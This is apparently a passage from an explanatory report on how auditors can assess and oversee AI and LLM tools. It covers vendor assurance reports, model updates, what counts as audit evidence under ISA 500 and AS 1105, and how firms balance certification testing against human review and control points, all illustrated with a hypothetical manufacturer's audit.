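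AS 2601 notes that such controls may be impracticable for a customer when the provider initiates transactions as well as processing them. An AI agent that orders supplies, approves the invoices and records the payments would create the same difficulty, because the company's staff would have no independent record to compare with the agent's. The auditor also could not simply ask the vendor to confirm the figures. The HKICPA warns that when a client keeps no independent records, a provider's confirmation only restates the provider's own records and is not reliable evidence on its own.

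Many AI tools come from a software company that rents an LLM from a second company and runs the tool on a third company's computers. The software company can include its subcontractors' controls in its assurance report or carve them out. If it carves them out, it still has to describe what the subcontractors do but ordinarily need not name them. The report on an audit tool could then cover the login system and the document store but exclude the LLM that writes the drafts. Under ISA 402, an auditor who needs evidence about the excluded part must apply the same requirements to the subcontractor, which would probably mean getting a second report from the LLM's developer. Including the subcontractor's controls avoids this but is harder to arrange because the subcontractor is generally not the service auditor's client.

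### What a favourable report supports

Suppose the audit firm obtains a favourable Type 2 report on the tool that drafted the memo on the board minutes, and the report covers access, data handling and change control.

| Question about the memo | What the report supports |
|---|---|
| Could another customer have read the minutes? | Good evidence that the vendor kept customers' data separate during the period |
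| Did the vendor keep the minutes or train a model on them? | Good evidence, if the control objectives cover this |
| Did the vendor approve and test its last model update? | Good evidence for updates within the period |
| Did the tool process all twelve sets of minutes? | Some evidence, but the firm must check that the associate uploaded all twelve |
| Does the memo leave out a legal claim? | Almost none |

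Evidence about controls is much more informative in payroll. Pay software applies fixed formulas, so if it deducts the right tax from a monthly salary of £3,000 and nobody alters it, it will almost certainly deduct the right tax from £3,100. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's internal control, an auditor who has tested a fully automated control may therefore rely on it the next year without repeating the test. The program must not have changed, and the controls over program changes, access and computer operations must still work.

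That inference is far weaker for an LLM, because its performance can vary between documents even if nobody has changed the model. Strong change control shows only that the firm is using the tool it thinks it is using.

Even ordinary software can fail on unfamiliar input. AS 2201 gives the example of an automated control whose designers assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts. The control would no longer be effective if negative amounts (credits) began to appear.

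### A model update after the report period

The manufacturer's own AI tool reads about 2,000 supplier invoices and credit notes a month and drafts the accounting entries. The company's financial year ends on 31 December. The vendor's Type 2 report, dated 20 October, covers the twelve months to 30 September. On 1 November, the vendor replaces the underlying LLM.

The report therefore covers the controls in force while the tool processed 18,000 of the year's 24,000 documents. The tool processed the other 6,000 after the test period, using the old model for the 2,000 from October and the new model for the 4,000 from November and December. Under AS 2601, service auditors should ask the provider about significant changes after the test period, but only up to the date of the report, so a customer could not expect this report to mention the update.

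In an American audit that includes an opinion on internal control, AS 2201 calls for additional procedures when significant time has passed since the tests. The team asks the manufacturer's management what has changed at the vendor. Management may have received a notice, signed a new contract, found errors or noticed that the tool's output looks different. The team then decides whether it needs more evidence, based on how much time has passed, how important the service is, any known errors and how significant the changes are. Three months might not matter much for a stable payroll program, but this vendor has replaced the component that reads the invoices, so the team asks for the update records through the manufacturer.

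The records show that two people approved the new model and that it made fewer errors than the old one on the vendor's test documents. This is good evidence that change control worked, but the vendor's test documents may differ from the manufacturer's. Suppose the manufacturer's staff check a random 60 of the 4,000 new entries and find that the tool recorded three credit notes as purchases. Recording a £1,000 credit note this way overstates purchases by £2,000, because the tool adds the amount instead of subtracting it. Three errors in 60 is 5%, which suggests about 200 wrong entries, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 560. The manufacturer should then check every credit note since 1 November.

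An audit firm has the same problem with the tools it uses itself. The FRC says one reason a firm may repeat its own certification tests is an update that materially alters a tool's performance, and it recommends controlling whether and how updates reach the tool. The right to stay on the old version until the firm finishes those tests could protect it better than a report that arrives months later.

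### What AI certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers the management systems of organizations that develop or use AI. To obtain a certificate, a company needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, and procedures for assessing risks and the effects of its systems on people. It must also manage its data, its suppliers and each system's life cycle, and audit and improve its own arrangements. An outside certification body examines all this, and a companion standard from July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

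The criteria set no minimum accuracy for summarizing minutes or recording invoices, so two certified vendors could sell tools with very different error rates. The certificate also gives an auditor less information than a Type 2 report, because it does not normally list individual tests and exceptions.

A SOC 2 report can come closer to addressing accuracy if the vendor includes the processing integrity category. The AICPA's 2017 criteria for that category concern whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized, judged against the vendor's own objectives. A vendor whose only objective was to return an answer to every request could meet that objective with wrong answers. If the objective were to extract lease end dates from a published set of contracts with no more than 1% wrong, the service auditor could usefully test accuracy.

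The IAASB added potential new assurance engagements to the third edition of its technology catalogue, which it uses to track matters that may later need a standard or guidance. Its guides on AI tools cover the audit firm's own duties. The guide on quality management before a firm deploys a tool is due in January or February 2027.

### What vendors keep back

Auditors have struggled to examine how outside providers work since well before LLMs. The Center for Audit Quality (2017) noted in guidance on audits of brokers and dealers that it can be hard to understand how a service organization produces its information, because its systems and controls are outside the client.

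The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) explains that AI vendors typically limit what they share about how they developed a tool in order to protect their intellectual property. This makes it hard for a firm deciding whether to approve the tool to establish whether it works as intended. Smaller firms tend to buy or license more of their tools than larger firms, which build more themselves. The IAASB understands from its outreach that the problem affects smaller firms disproportionately, and that their leaders are reluctant to adopt outside tools because they want to avoid regulatory scrutiny. It gives no figures for the size of the effect. Participants in the IAASB's roundtables wanted transparency about each tool's capabilities, limitations and handling of data.

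Large firms have this problem too when they rent an LLM. The FRC accepts that a firm may be unable to evaluate a component's internal logic or get outside assurance about it. The FRC believes this does not rule out using the component, but may affect how much the firm tests it.

### Shared testing and its limits

A service auditor could reduce the problem of secrecy. A vendor might show one auditor, under a duty of confidentiality, records that it would never send to hundreds of customers. Sharing the cost would also allow much larger tests, which matters because small tests reveal little about rare errors. If a tool makes no errors on n randomly chosen test documents, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar documents is below roughly:

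3 ÷ n

A small firm with time to test 30 documents could therefore rule out only error rates above about 10%, even if the tool got every document right. A shared programme that tested 3,000 documents and found no errors could rule out rates above 0.1%.

This holds only for similar documents. Suppose a tool misses something important in 1% of typed minutes and 15% of handwritten ones. If 95% of the documents in the shared test are typed, the tool's expected error rate is (0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 15%), or 1.7%. For a firm whose clients write 60% of their minutes by hand, it is (0.4 × 1%) + (0.6 × 15%), or 9.4%, so the firm would greatly underestimate its error rate if it relied on the shared figure.

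The FRC warns that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected data, can undermine reliance on the vendor's testing. Differences in how firms instruct and configure the tool can have a similar effect. The FRC considers that outside assurance may provide valuable information, but that a firm may still test the tool in its own use case. This wording allows such testing but does not require it, so a firm has to judge when the outside evidence is close enough to its own use.

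Shared reports would be more useful if they gave separate results for each kind of document. The firm in the example could then calculate the 9.4% itself and use its 30 tests on whatever the shared set left out, such as minutes in another language. The auditing standard AS 2601 offers a possible model. It lets service auditors check transactions and balances, as well as controls, through procedures that the provider, the customer and their auditors agree on. A service auditor could similarly run an AI tool on an agreed set of documents and list its errors.

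Such a report could replace much of a small firm's general testing, but it could not show whether this client's memo omits the legal claim in the October minutes. Someone at the firm would still have to check the memo against the minutes.

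## When does an AI output count as evidence?

Most of what auditors rely on is ordinary information, such as contracts, invoices and letters from banks, rather than the work of a specialist or service organization. ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, and the PCAOB's AS 1105 set the rules for judging what such information is worth. Neither has a separate category for AI output, so an auditor who wants to use an AI draft as evidence must assess it as they would any other document.

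### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Audit evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The FRC's text of ISA 500 defines appropriateness as relevance and reliability. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of material misstatement is higher, and less corroboration when the evidence is better. But under the PCAOB's AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

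Suppose the manufacturer in the imaginary audit rents a warehouse from 31 December, the last day of its financial year. The lease runs for five years, with rent of £500,000 due at the end of each year. Clause 14 lets the manufacturer extend the lease for three more years at the same rent. The manufacturer has to record what it owes under the lease as a liability. The signed lease is highly relevant to the amount of rent, but much less relevant to whether the manufacturer will extend, because it shows only that the option exists.

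The reliability of information depends on where it came from and how it reached the auditor. A copy of a lease that the landlord sends directly to the auditor is generally more reliable than one from the audited company's files, because the company had no chance to alter it. The company's copy is more reliable if the company has good controls over it, such as allowing only the legal department to replace signed contracts. Reading the lease is also more reliable than asking the finance manager what it says. An auditor who reads only an AI summary of the lease likewise has a secondhand account of it.

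An auditor can't easily treat an AI tool as an independent outside source. ISA 500 recognizes external information sources, such as a publisher of property prices. The Irish regulator's text, IAASA's *ISA 500* (2023), requires their information to be suitable for a broad range of users, and an answer that an LLM generates for one auditor's prompt hardly fits that description. If the tool's output includes a 12% rise in local warehouse rents and cites a published index, the index is the outside source and the auditor should look up the figure there.

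### Electronic information in American audits

The PCAOB (2024) amended its standards on audit evidence (AS 1105) and responding to risks to cover the use of software to analyse electronic information. The changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a company with a December year end, they first apply to the audit of its 2026 accounts.

According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes should achieve each objective. For example, an auditor might run a tool on sixty leases both to find unusual terms and to test the recorded rents. Even if the rents were accurate, the auditor would still need to search adequately for unusual terms. The amendments also emphasize that information must be detailed enough to be relevant. A correct total for all sixty rents could hide two large errors that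 cancel out.

Paragraph .10A of AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to its auditor, such as the landlord's signed PDF. The auditor must understand the source of the information and how the company receives, maintains and processes it (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must also test either the information, to see whether the company changed it, or the controls over it. The company's processing can include an AI tool. If the manufacturer's contract software misreads a figure when it converts the landlord's scan into text, the auditor's tool may start from a document that differs from the one the landlord signed.

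In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025) told the PCAOB that its member firms still had questions about this paragraph and that some were concerned about their ability to comply with it. The PCAOB issued a policy statement that September, and its staff published examples. The PCAOB's staff guidance, *Evaluating the reliability of external information*, explains that the paragraph does not prescribe the nature, timing or extent of the auditor's procedures, and that work under other standards may also satisfy it.

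### The IAASB's proposals of August 2026

The IAASB (2026) has proposed revisions to ISA 500, to ISA 330 on responding to risks, and to ISA 520 on analytical procedures, which compare recorded figures with the auditor's expectations. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB aims to finalise the standards in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan 2024–2027*, 2026). They would apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, so a company with a December year end might first be audited under them for 2030.

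The existing definition of audit evidence, in IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2022), covers any information the auditor uses to reach conclusions. Under the proposed standards, information would become evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it, as the Australian standard-setter explains in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026). An AI memo that an associate lightly edits and saves to the file would therefore not count as evidence.

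Auditors may use technology to perform audit procedures, but under a working draft of the IAASB's guidance, reproduced in a March agenda paper by the AUASB (2026), they must still evaluate whether the tool's output is relevant and reliable. A firm might argue that the output is evidence because running the tool was an audit procedure, but it would still need to make this evaluation. The evaluation may need to be more extensive if the source is unstructured text, if the output needs interpretation, or if it is hard to trace the output to its inputs. An LLM's summary of a lease could easily meet all three conditions.

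The proposals would require auditors to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, not just consider them as the current standard requires. They list accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliability. The auditor would decide which of these matter for the purpose, then test controls over the information or perform other procedures to get evidence about them. The authenticity of the lease and the accuracy of the figure would matter most for establishing the warehouse rent, while completeness would matter most for establishing that the manufacturer has no other obligations under the lease.

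A proposed change to ISA 330 could make omissions in AI drafts more serious. Auditors must currently perform substantive procedures, which test the figures themselves, on every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, even where they consider the risk low. The IAASB would remove this requirement to reinforce the more robust risk assessment that auditors must now perform. After testing, auditors would have to evaluate whether the evidence adequately addresses the risks. In March the AUASB's staff called the removal potentially problematic because risk assessments may be imperfect and controls can fail. They also noted that the PCAOB requires substantive tests even where risk is low.

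The staff's objection is stronger when an AI tool drafts the risk assessment. If a memo leaves out a legal claim, the team may see no risk in the related balance and no longer have a duty to test it. Under the current rule, testing a material balance gives the team another chance to find the claim.

The IAASB decided against requirements for particular technologies because technology is changing quickly and the standards need to stay flexible. It put its guidance on technological tools in an appendix to ISA 500 instead. Detailed rules for the LLMs of 2026 could be obsolete before they took effect, which supports this choice. However, general rules are harder to enforce because an inspector cannot point to a specific check on AI output that the firm skipped. The PIOB (2026), which oversees the IAASB, stressed clarity and enforceability and encouraged the IAASB to consult regulators about overreliance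 on technology.

Some national bodies are more specific. *12 building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools* (2025), from the Dutch regulator AFM, includes the condition that a generative AI tool's outcomes be verifiable or replicable. For an LLM, verification is the better test, because a tool can give the same wrong answer every time.

Stronger evaluation would also cost money. The XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter, expects in *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026) that some audits may need more work on reliability and that smaller practices may face proportionately higher costs. Those practices may also gain the most from an AI tool that saves time, but the extra checking could offset part of that gain.

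### An output that points to evidence

The auditor's checks depend on how the team uses the output. Suppose the auditor uses the tool to find notable terms in a warehouse lease, and it identifies an option to extend in clause 14. The auditor then reads that clause in the lease. The lease is the evidence and the output only shows where to look, so the auditor will notice immediately if the tool has cited the wrong clause.

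The auditor must check that the document is the complete signed lease, with any amendments, and that the clause supports the tool's statement. The auditor should also read the conditions attached to the clause, which may, for example, require the manufacturer to give a year's notice before extending the lease.

The tool may also have left out a clause. Suppose clause 22 requires the manufacturer to restore the building when it moves out, which could add another liability to the accounts. An auditor who reads only the clauses the tool cited would miss clause 22.

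The output can help the auditor establish that the lease contains an extension option, but it is weak evidence that the lease contains nothing else important. For that, someone must read the whole lease, or the firm needs good evidence that the tool rarely misses important clauses.

### An output that transforms evidence

Now suppose the tool copies the rent and the lease term into a spreadsheet, and the auditor uses those figures to test the liability. For n equal annual payments of P at a discount rate r, with the first due in a year, the liability is:

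P × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

At a discount rate of 6%, the liability is £2.11 million for a five-year term and £3.10 million for an eight-year term. If the tool adds the three optional years without explanation, it raises the auditor's figure by about £1 million. The auditor might then report an error in accounts that are correct, or accept an incorrect liability because it matches the spreadsheet.

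The auditor should trace each figure in the spreadsheet back to the lease to check its accuracy. To check completeness, the auditor must also search the lease for payments missing from the spreadsheet, such as a fixed service charge. The discount rate needs separate support because the lease may not state one. The auditor should also recompute the liability using the formula above.

None of these checks would help if the tool had read an unsigned draft of the lease, because the auditor would be comparing the figures with the wrong document, so the auditor has to find out which version the tool read. The AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025) recommends that tools produce an audit trail of the data they used and the logic they applied. For this lease, a link from each figure to the page it came from would make the checks much quicker.

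With sixty leases, checking every figure could take longer than extracting them by hand, so the auditor might check a sample instead. The sample should include any leases with an unusual layout.

### An output offered as the conclusion

Suppose instead that the auditor asks whether the manufacturer's recorded liability of £2.11 million is right. The tool answers yes, because the manufacturer is not reasonably certain to extend the lease. Under international accounting rules, the optional years count towards the liability only if the manufacturer is reasonably certain to extend. The tool has therefore made the judgement that determines whether the liability is £2.11 million or £3.10 million.

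The auditor cannot make that judgement from the lease alone. Suppose the manufacturer has just spent £1.2 million on storage racking that it cannot move and should last ten years. Leaving after five years would waste much of that money, which makes an extension more likely. A tool given only the lease could not take the racking into account. The auditor would need to see the racking and its invoices, compare the rent with local rents, and ask management about its plans for the site.

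An AI tool's answer is an argument, and it is no more evidence for its conclusion than a colleague's opinion would be. It can still help the auditor, who can check the facts it depends on, look for facts it leaves out, and then reach a conclusion from the underlying evidence.

The auditor may also have to defend that conclusion to the company. The AUASB points out that an auditor may be unable to challenge the company's judgements if nobody can explain the data and logic behind the tool's output. A finance director who prefers five years would rightly refuse to accept eight just because the auditor's software produced that figure.

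### When two AI outputs agree

An auditor who doubts an output may run the tool again or try a second tool. If the outputs differ, the auditor learns with little effort that at least one is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is harder to interpret because both outputs may contain the same mistake.

Suppose each of two tools misses 10% of the extension options in a large set of leases. Let p be that miss rate and ρ the correlation between the tools' misses, which is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same options. The share of options that both tools miss is:

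p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Out of 1,000 extension options, each tool would miss 100. If their misses were unrelated, both tools would miss the same 10. If the misses had a correlation of 0.7, both would miss the same 73, so the second tool would find only 27 of the 100 that the first one missed.

Such a correlation can arise when two products run on the same LLM, because an unusual phrase that causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the other. Models from different developers may also have learned from similar text.

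Even different models will make the same mistake if they share a defective source. If the scan of the warehouse lease is missing the page with clause 14, neither tool can find the extension option, and a careful person reading the same scan could not find it either. A shared prompt can have a similar effect. If the auditor asks both tools only for the rent and the length of the initial term, neither is likely to mention the option.

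A second AI output is more informative if the user first changes whatever might have caused an error in the original. An auditor using AI to review a lease could ask the landlord for a complete copy in case a page was missing, and could prompt for every clause that might change the length of the lease in case the first prompt was too narrow. A person who reads the lease before seeing either output would avoid the weaknesses the models share.

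Auditors have a similar concern about the data they use to predict a company's balances. In comments on the draft of ISA 520, the AUASB's staff suggested guidance that this data should come from a source independent of the figures being tested. An AI tool that predicts the manufacturer's rent expense from the manufacturer's own ledger would probably reproduce any error in that ledger.

### When the client's AI wrote the document

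The two tools may also be on opposite sides of the audit. Suppose the manufacturer's finance team uses AI to draft a paper explaining why the lease term is five years. The paper cites a side letter in which the landlord withdrew the extension option, but the AI tool made the letter up. The auditor's tool then processes the paper, accepts its argument and cites the letter in a memo. A manager who compares the two documents would see agreement, but only because the memo repeats the paper.

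The auditor should ask to see the letter and treat the paper as information that the company produced, and so evaluate its accuracy and completeness. The AUASB also advises auditors to understand the company's AI application and consider how management reviews its inputs, assumptions, logic and outputs. If the auditor cannot get access to the data and logic, and no suitable alternative procedures are possible, the auditor may face a limitation on the scope of the audit. The signed contract is an easy alternative for one lease, but an alternative could be much harder to find for an AI-generated estimate based on millions of customer records.

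The letter might also exist but be forged. The AUASB warns that someone could use AI to fabricate third-party documents, and suggests that auditors may need to rely more on independent sources such as direct confirmations. Here, the auditor could get the landlord's contact details independently of the manufacturer, then write to the landlord to ask for the lease and every later change to it.

The IAASB is proposing similar changes. ISA 200, its standard on an auditor's overall objectives, lets auditors accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, and the board proposes to remove that wording. The PIOB welcomed the change, noting that auditor failures over falsified documents had featured in some major scandals. Under the draft of ISA 500, auditors would still not have to consider the authenticity of every document, but the side letter would deserve the effort because it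 would strongly support leaving £1.0 million out of the liability. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) reports that the board is also revising its standard on external confirmations, with a consultation due to open in February 2027 if the board approves the draft.

### Machine output in American courts

An auditor mostly decides how much weight to give evidence, but an American judge may first have to decide whether a jury can hear it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must be based on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A proposed Rule 707 would apply these tests to some machine output when a party offers it without an expert.

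Suppose the landlord sues the manufacturer for damage to the warehouse and offers an AI estimate of the repair costs. Under the proposed rule, the landlord would have to show that the tool had enough information about the building, that its method was reliable for such estimates, and that it applied the method properly in this case. A vendor's accuracy figures would help show that the method was reliable, but could not establish that the tool had enough information or applied the method properly. An audit partner has to ask much the same questions about an AI-drafted conclusion.

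One objection to the proposal is that judges can already exclude unreliable evidence under existing rules. Another is that it could encourage parties to offer machine output without an expert, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine about the method. It is also hard to define which outputs need such scrutiny, since few people would want reliability hearings for tools as simple as calculators. Auditors can avoid some of these difficulties because they can gather better evidence when an output is doubtful, whereas a judge generally has to rule on what the parties offer.

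## How should checking be split between testing the tool and reviewing its output?

Before any team uses an AI tool, an audit firm can test it on documents for which the firm already knows the right answers. The firm can also have someone review each output. It pays for testing once per version of the tool but for review with every output, so it has good reason to ask how much review a good test result can replace.

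### Duties of the firm and the audit team

Standards already separate the two kinds of checking. ISQM 1 applies to the audit firm as a whole, which sets objectives for the quality of its work, identifies what could stop it from meeting them, responds to those risks and monitors whether the responses work. Some objectives concern technology. Under the British version, a firm must obtain or develop appropriate technological resources, maintain them, and document how it has dealt with the risk of falling short. Firms often meet this duty by certifying their tools.

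The PCAOB's equivalent, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026. In June the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The board voted in September to ease the standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC has since approved the amendments without changing the effective date (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*).

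ISA 220 (Revised) and its American counterpart, AS 1201, apply to individual audits. The partner directs and supervises the team and reviews its work. The partner can delegate many of these tasks but remains responsible for them. Under AS 1201, the right amount of supervision depends partly on the risk of misstatement and on the knowledge, skill and ability of the person doing the work. For an AI tool, the firm's test results are the closest substitute for knowing a person's ability.

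Both levels of checking apply when a team decides to use an approved tool. The AUASB advises firms to approve a tool centrally and then approve its specific uses on each engagement. In the imaginary audit, a central team might have approved the tool for summarizing board minutes in English, but the partner would still have to notice that some of the manufacturer's minutes are in German.

### Three risks and four mitigations

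The FRC wrote its March 2026 guidance for the central teams that build AI tools and write the instructions for using them. The guidance divides the risks to audit quality into three categories.

The output may have one or more of the five faults, from hallucination to inconsistency. The cause may be the LLM, the user's input or the way the tool's parts work together. For example, one component might split the minutes into sections and separate a board decision from its condition. The LLM could then summarize each section faithfully and still give the wrong impression of the decision.

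The team may misuse a good output. An auditor might misread its scope, as in the FRC's example of the lease summaries, or misunderstand its role in the audit. The FRC also describes an auditor who treats a risk assessment tool's output as a conclusion, when the firm meant it only to inform the auditor's own judgement.

Finally, the firm's methodology may not comply with auditing standards. Suppose a firm tells its teams that an AI scan of every supplier invoice can replace all other tests of purchases. Even if the scan read each invoice correctly, it could not show that the goods arrived. Reviewing individual outputs would not reveal this, because every reviewer would be following the same faulty instructions. The FRC does not expect an AI procedure to be exactly as persuasive as the one it replaces, provided the firm doesn't overstate what the procedure shows and the audit as a whole meets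 the standards.

The FRC sorts ways to reduce the risk of deficient output into four categories. The table shows how the hypothetical firm in the FRC's board-minutes example uses each one.

| Mitigation | What the firm does for board minutes |
|---|---|
| System design and development | The tool summarizes each meeting, looks for themes across the year, then combines the results. It cites a passage for every statement and includes a matter if in doubt about its relevance |
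| Certification | A central team tests the tool on minutes from entities of different sizes and sectors, and refines the prompts when it finds deficiencies |
| Staff education and governance | Auditors must use prewritten prompts. Training covers automation bias and the deficiencies that testing revealed |
| Human review and oversight | An auditor compares the summary with the minutes |

The FRC ties certification to a tool's particular use, so a certificate for summarizing minutes would not cover contracts, even if the same LLM does both jobs. The tests may include ordinary documents, unusual ones, a diverse range, and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. In June 2025 the FRC (2025) also published a review of how the six largest firms certify new audit technology.

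Training and review by other team members can reduce the risk of misuse. To avoid a faulty methodology, the FRC recommends involving the firm's methodology specialists while its technical staff develop the tool, so that each group learns the other's assumptions.

### How testing and review trade off

The FRC lets firms decide how much of each mitigation to use, depending on the others. A less extensive review may be appropriate if a tool consistently does well in tests and the firm has trained its staff to use it, but the review may need to be more extensive if testers often find deficiencies or the firm is unsure how staff will use the tool. Test results are less informative if auditors write their own prompts, because the firm tested the tool with different ones.

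A simple formula shows how the two kinds of checking combine. If e is the share of relevant items that a tool gets wrong, and c is the catch rate, the share of those errors that reviewers find, then the share of items still wrong after review is:

e × (1 − c)

Suppose one firm's tool gets 10% of items wrong and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Another firm's tool gets 2% wrong and nobody reviews the output. Both firms end up with 2% of items wrong.

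Certification measures only e. To measure c, a firm would have to give its reviewers drafts containing known errors and count how many they find. If the first firm had only assumed its 80% catch rate and the true rate was 40%, 6% of items would still be wrong after review. The FRC recognizes that reviewers may not reliably identify deficiencies, and lists this among the reasons for a firm to control a tool's use more tightly. But a firm needs some evidence about its reviewers to tell whether this reason applies.

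The FRC also says that the confidence a firm needs depends on how the team will use the output. It accepts a higher risk of deficient output if the AI procedure still reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternatives would. For example, suppose 20 of a company's 2,000 contracts contain an unusual refund clause. An auditor who reads 40 contracts at random will find, on average, 0.4 contracts with the clause. A tool that reads all 2,000 and misses 10% of the clauses will find 18, so the auditor is better informed with the tool despite its errors.

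The FRC's website has a version of *AI in audit* (2025) that an AI tool converted from a PDF into a web page. A notice at the top warns that no human has verified the conversion and directs readers to the official PDF. Using a warning instead of a review may be adequate for improving accessibility, because anyone who needs certainty can check the original. An audit partner can't do the same with a doubtful memo, because investors can't look in the audit file to check it.

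### Board minutes and contract selection

The FRC reaches opposite conclusions about reviewing the tool's output in its two worked examples. In the board-minutes example, the firm requires the auditor to read the minutes and confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The auditor then looks more closely at passages that affect the risk assessment or conflict with what the team knew about the company.

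The firm considered a more complex tool that might have made reading the minutes unnecessary. It decided that current models might not be consistent enough, and that it could get the confidence it needed more efficiently by having someone read the minutes. Because an auditor reads the minutes, the firm can tolerate more deficiencies in the tool when certifying it.

This approach saves little reading time, but it lets the auditor concentrate on the most relevant passages, and the tool may detect a theme spread over several meetings. The firm's guidance also suggests that the reviewer should have an appropriate understanding of the company. In the imaginary audit, the reviewer should probably be the manager, since the first-year associate may know little about the manufacturer.

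In the contract example, auditors use the tool to select which contracts to test when checking how a company has recorded its revenue. The tool searches each contract for signs of risk. Some signs are easy to recognize, such as a refund term or an unusually long contract. Others require evaluation, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once. The tool calculates a risk score for each contract, and the auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold.

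Nobody reviews each classification. The auditors check only whether the overall result is consistent with their understanding of the company, and watch for signs of a systematic fault while testing the selected contracts. The FRC therefore considers the tool's performance in certification tests a good proxy for its performance in use.

What auditors would do without the tool partly explains the difference. They would read all the minutes, so skipping that step would remove a check the audit already had. But they would test only a sample of contracts, chosen by another imperfect method. The hypothetical firm compares the tool with other risk-based ways of selecting a sample, which is an easier standard to meet than reading everything.

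Auditors also follow up the outputs differently. They test the contracts that the tool selects, so a false alarm takes some time but does not put a false statement in the accounts. Their other work on revenue gives them more chances to find an error that the tool missed. But if a summary leaves out a legal claim and nobody reads the minutes, there may be no later step that reveals it.

A central team can also test the contract tool more precisely than the minutes tool, because there is usually a definite answer to whether a contract contains a refund term. A remark in the minutes may matter to one audit and not another, depending on the company and on what else the audit team knows, so good results for other companies are weaker evidence of how well the tool will work for this one.

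### The contracts nobody tests

The weakness of the contract example is that auditors look closely at only the contracts the tool selects. Suppose the manufacturer has 800 sales contracts, 40 of which are higher risk, and the tool selects 60, including 36 of those 40. The auditors will see the 24 false alarms during testing, but they won't see the four risky contracts the tool missed, because nobody tests the other 740.

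If the auditors randomly checked 60 of the 740 unselected contracts, they would have only about a 29% chance of including any of the four. A central team could instead assemble 500 contracts that experts had identified as higher risk and count how many the tool misses. In this case, testing the tool gives much better evidence than reviewing its output on one audit, provided the test contracts resemble the manufacturer's.

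The firm in the FRC's example addresses that condition by letting teams use the tool only where the engagement, the company, its revenue and its contracts all meet set criteria. The firm can also lower the score threshold, so that the tool selects more contracts and misses fewer risky ones. Auditors would then have more contracts to test, so the firm would have to weigh testing the tool against ordinary audit work as well as against reviewing the tool's output.

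False alarms can reveal what a tool has missed. The FRC gives an example in which a tool checks journals, the entries in a company's accounting records, for possible fraud. It flags a group of journals because their values are unusual for entries with the same description posted at the same time of day. The auditors find that the values are correct, then realize that the other journals with that description, which the tool had treated as normal, might be the odd ones. When they examine these, they find genuine transactions with the wrong descriptions.

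The auditors could do this only because the tool showed why it had flagged each journal. If it had only listed them, the auditors might have cleared the false alarms and moved on.

### Control points in agentic tools

An agentic tool may complete many steps before producing a final output, so a review at the end can come too late to be useful. The FRC uses the term "control point" for a moment when a person reviews an intermediate result, authorizes an action or decides what the system does next.

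Suppose an agent matches the manufacturer's payments to its invoices. The firm might set one control point after the agent drafts its plan, another before it emails a supplier about a missing invoice, and another after every 500 payments. When reviewing the plan, the auditor could notice that it leaves out payments in foreign currencies. Someone reviewing the finished list of matches might miss the omission, because every match on the list could be correct.

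Errors can also accumulate between steps. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of ten steps right, and never corrects an earlier error, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

If an auditor found and corrected every error after step five, the chance would rise to about 90%. An early control point also saves work because the agent has fewer steps to repeat after an error. The FRC recommends choosing control points based on where the main risks are and how much harm an unnoticed error could do. Certification tests may help to identify the main risks.

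The contract tool uses a more flexible control point, with prompts that tell the LLM to refer a passage to an auditor when it is not confident about how to treat it. This focuses the auditor's time on difficult passages, but it depends on the LLM flagging them. The firm therefore includes deliberately ambiguous contracts in its certification tests to check whether the tool refers them to a person. A tool that passes may still misread a clause with high confidence and fail to refer it.

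Control points can also introduce errors. If an auditor doesn't understand the task, or approves whatever the agent proposes, the agent may continue in the wrong direction with the auditor's approval on record. The FRC counts such decisions among the human inputs that can make an output deficient.

### When to test a tool again

Apart from updates that materially alter performance, the FRC's reasons for a firm to recertify a tool are:

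- a materially different use
- performance problems
- relevant changes to auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies
- the passage of time

A firm "may choose" to recertify for these reasons, so it has to decide what counts as a material change. Using the board-minutes tool on audit committee minutes might be close enough to the original use, but using it on letters from the tax authorities probably would not be. The FRC also suggests monitoring the tool in use for patterns of failure and unexpected behaviour, which could reveal a problem before any of the other reasons for recertifying arises.

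When a vendor updates its tool continuously without identifiable version numbers, the FRC expects the firm to document how it makes sure the tool remains appropriate. The firm could run the same 50 test documents through the tool every month and investigate any new errors. A fixed set makes changes easier to spot, though it could miss a decline in performance on other kinds of documents.

A firm can also learn from a limited release. According to the FRC, firms may give a tool to a few teams before full certification, and those teams often carry out the usual procedure in full as well as the AI procedure. Doing both is expensive, but it lets the firm compare the tool with its own auditors on real client work. If each reviewer checks the AI draft without seeing the usual procedure's results, the firm can also estimate how often reviewers catch the tool's errors.

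### What the firm must document

The FRC's June 2025 guidance divides the records between the firm's central files and each audit file. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the documentation it can keep centrally. The main records for tools that perform audit procedures are as follows.

| Subject | Central records | Audit file |
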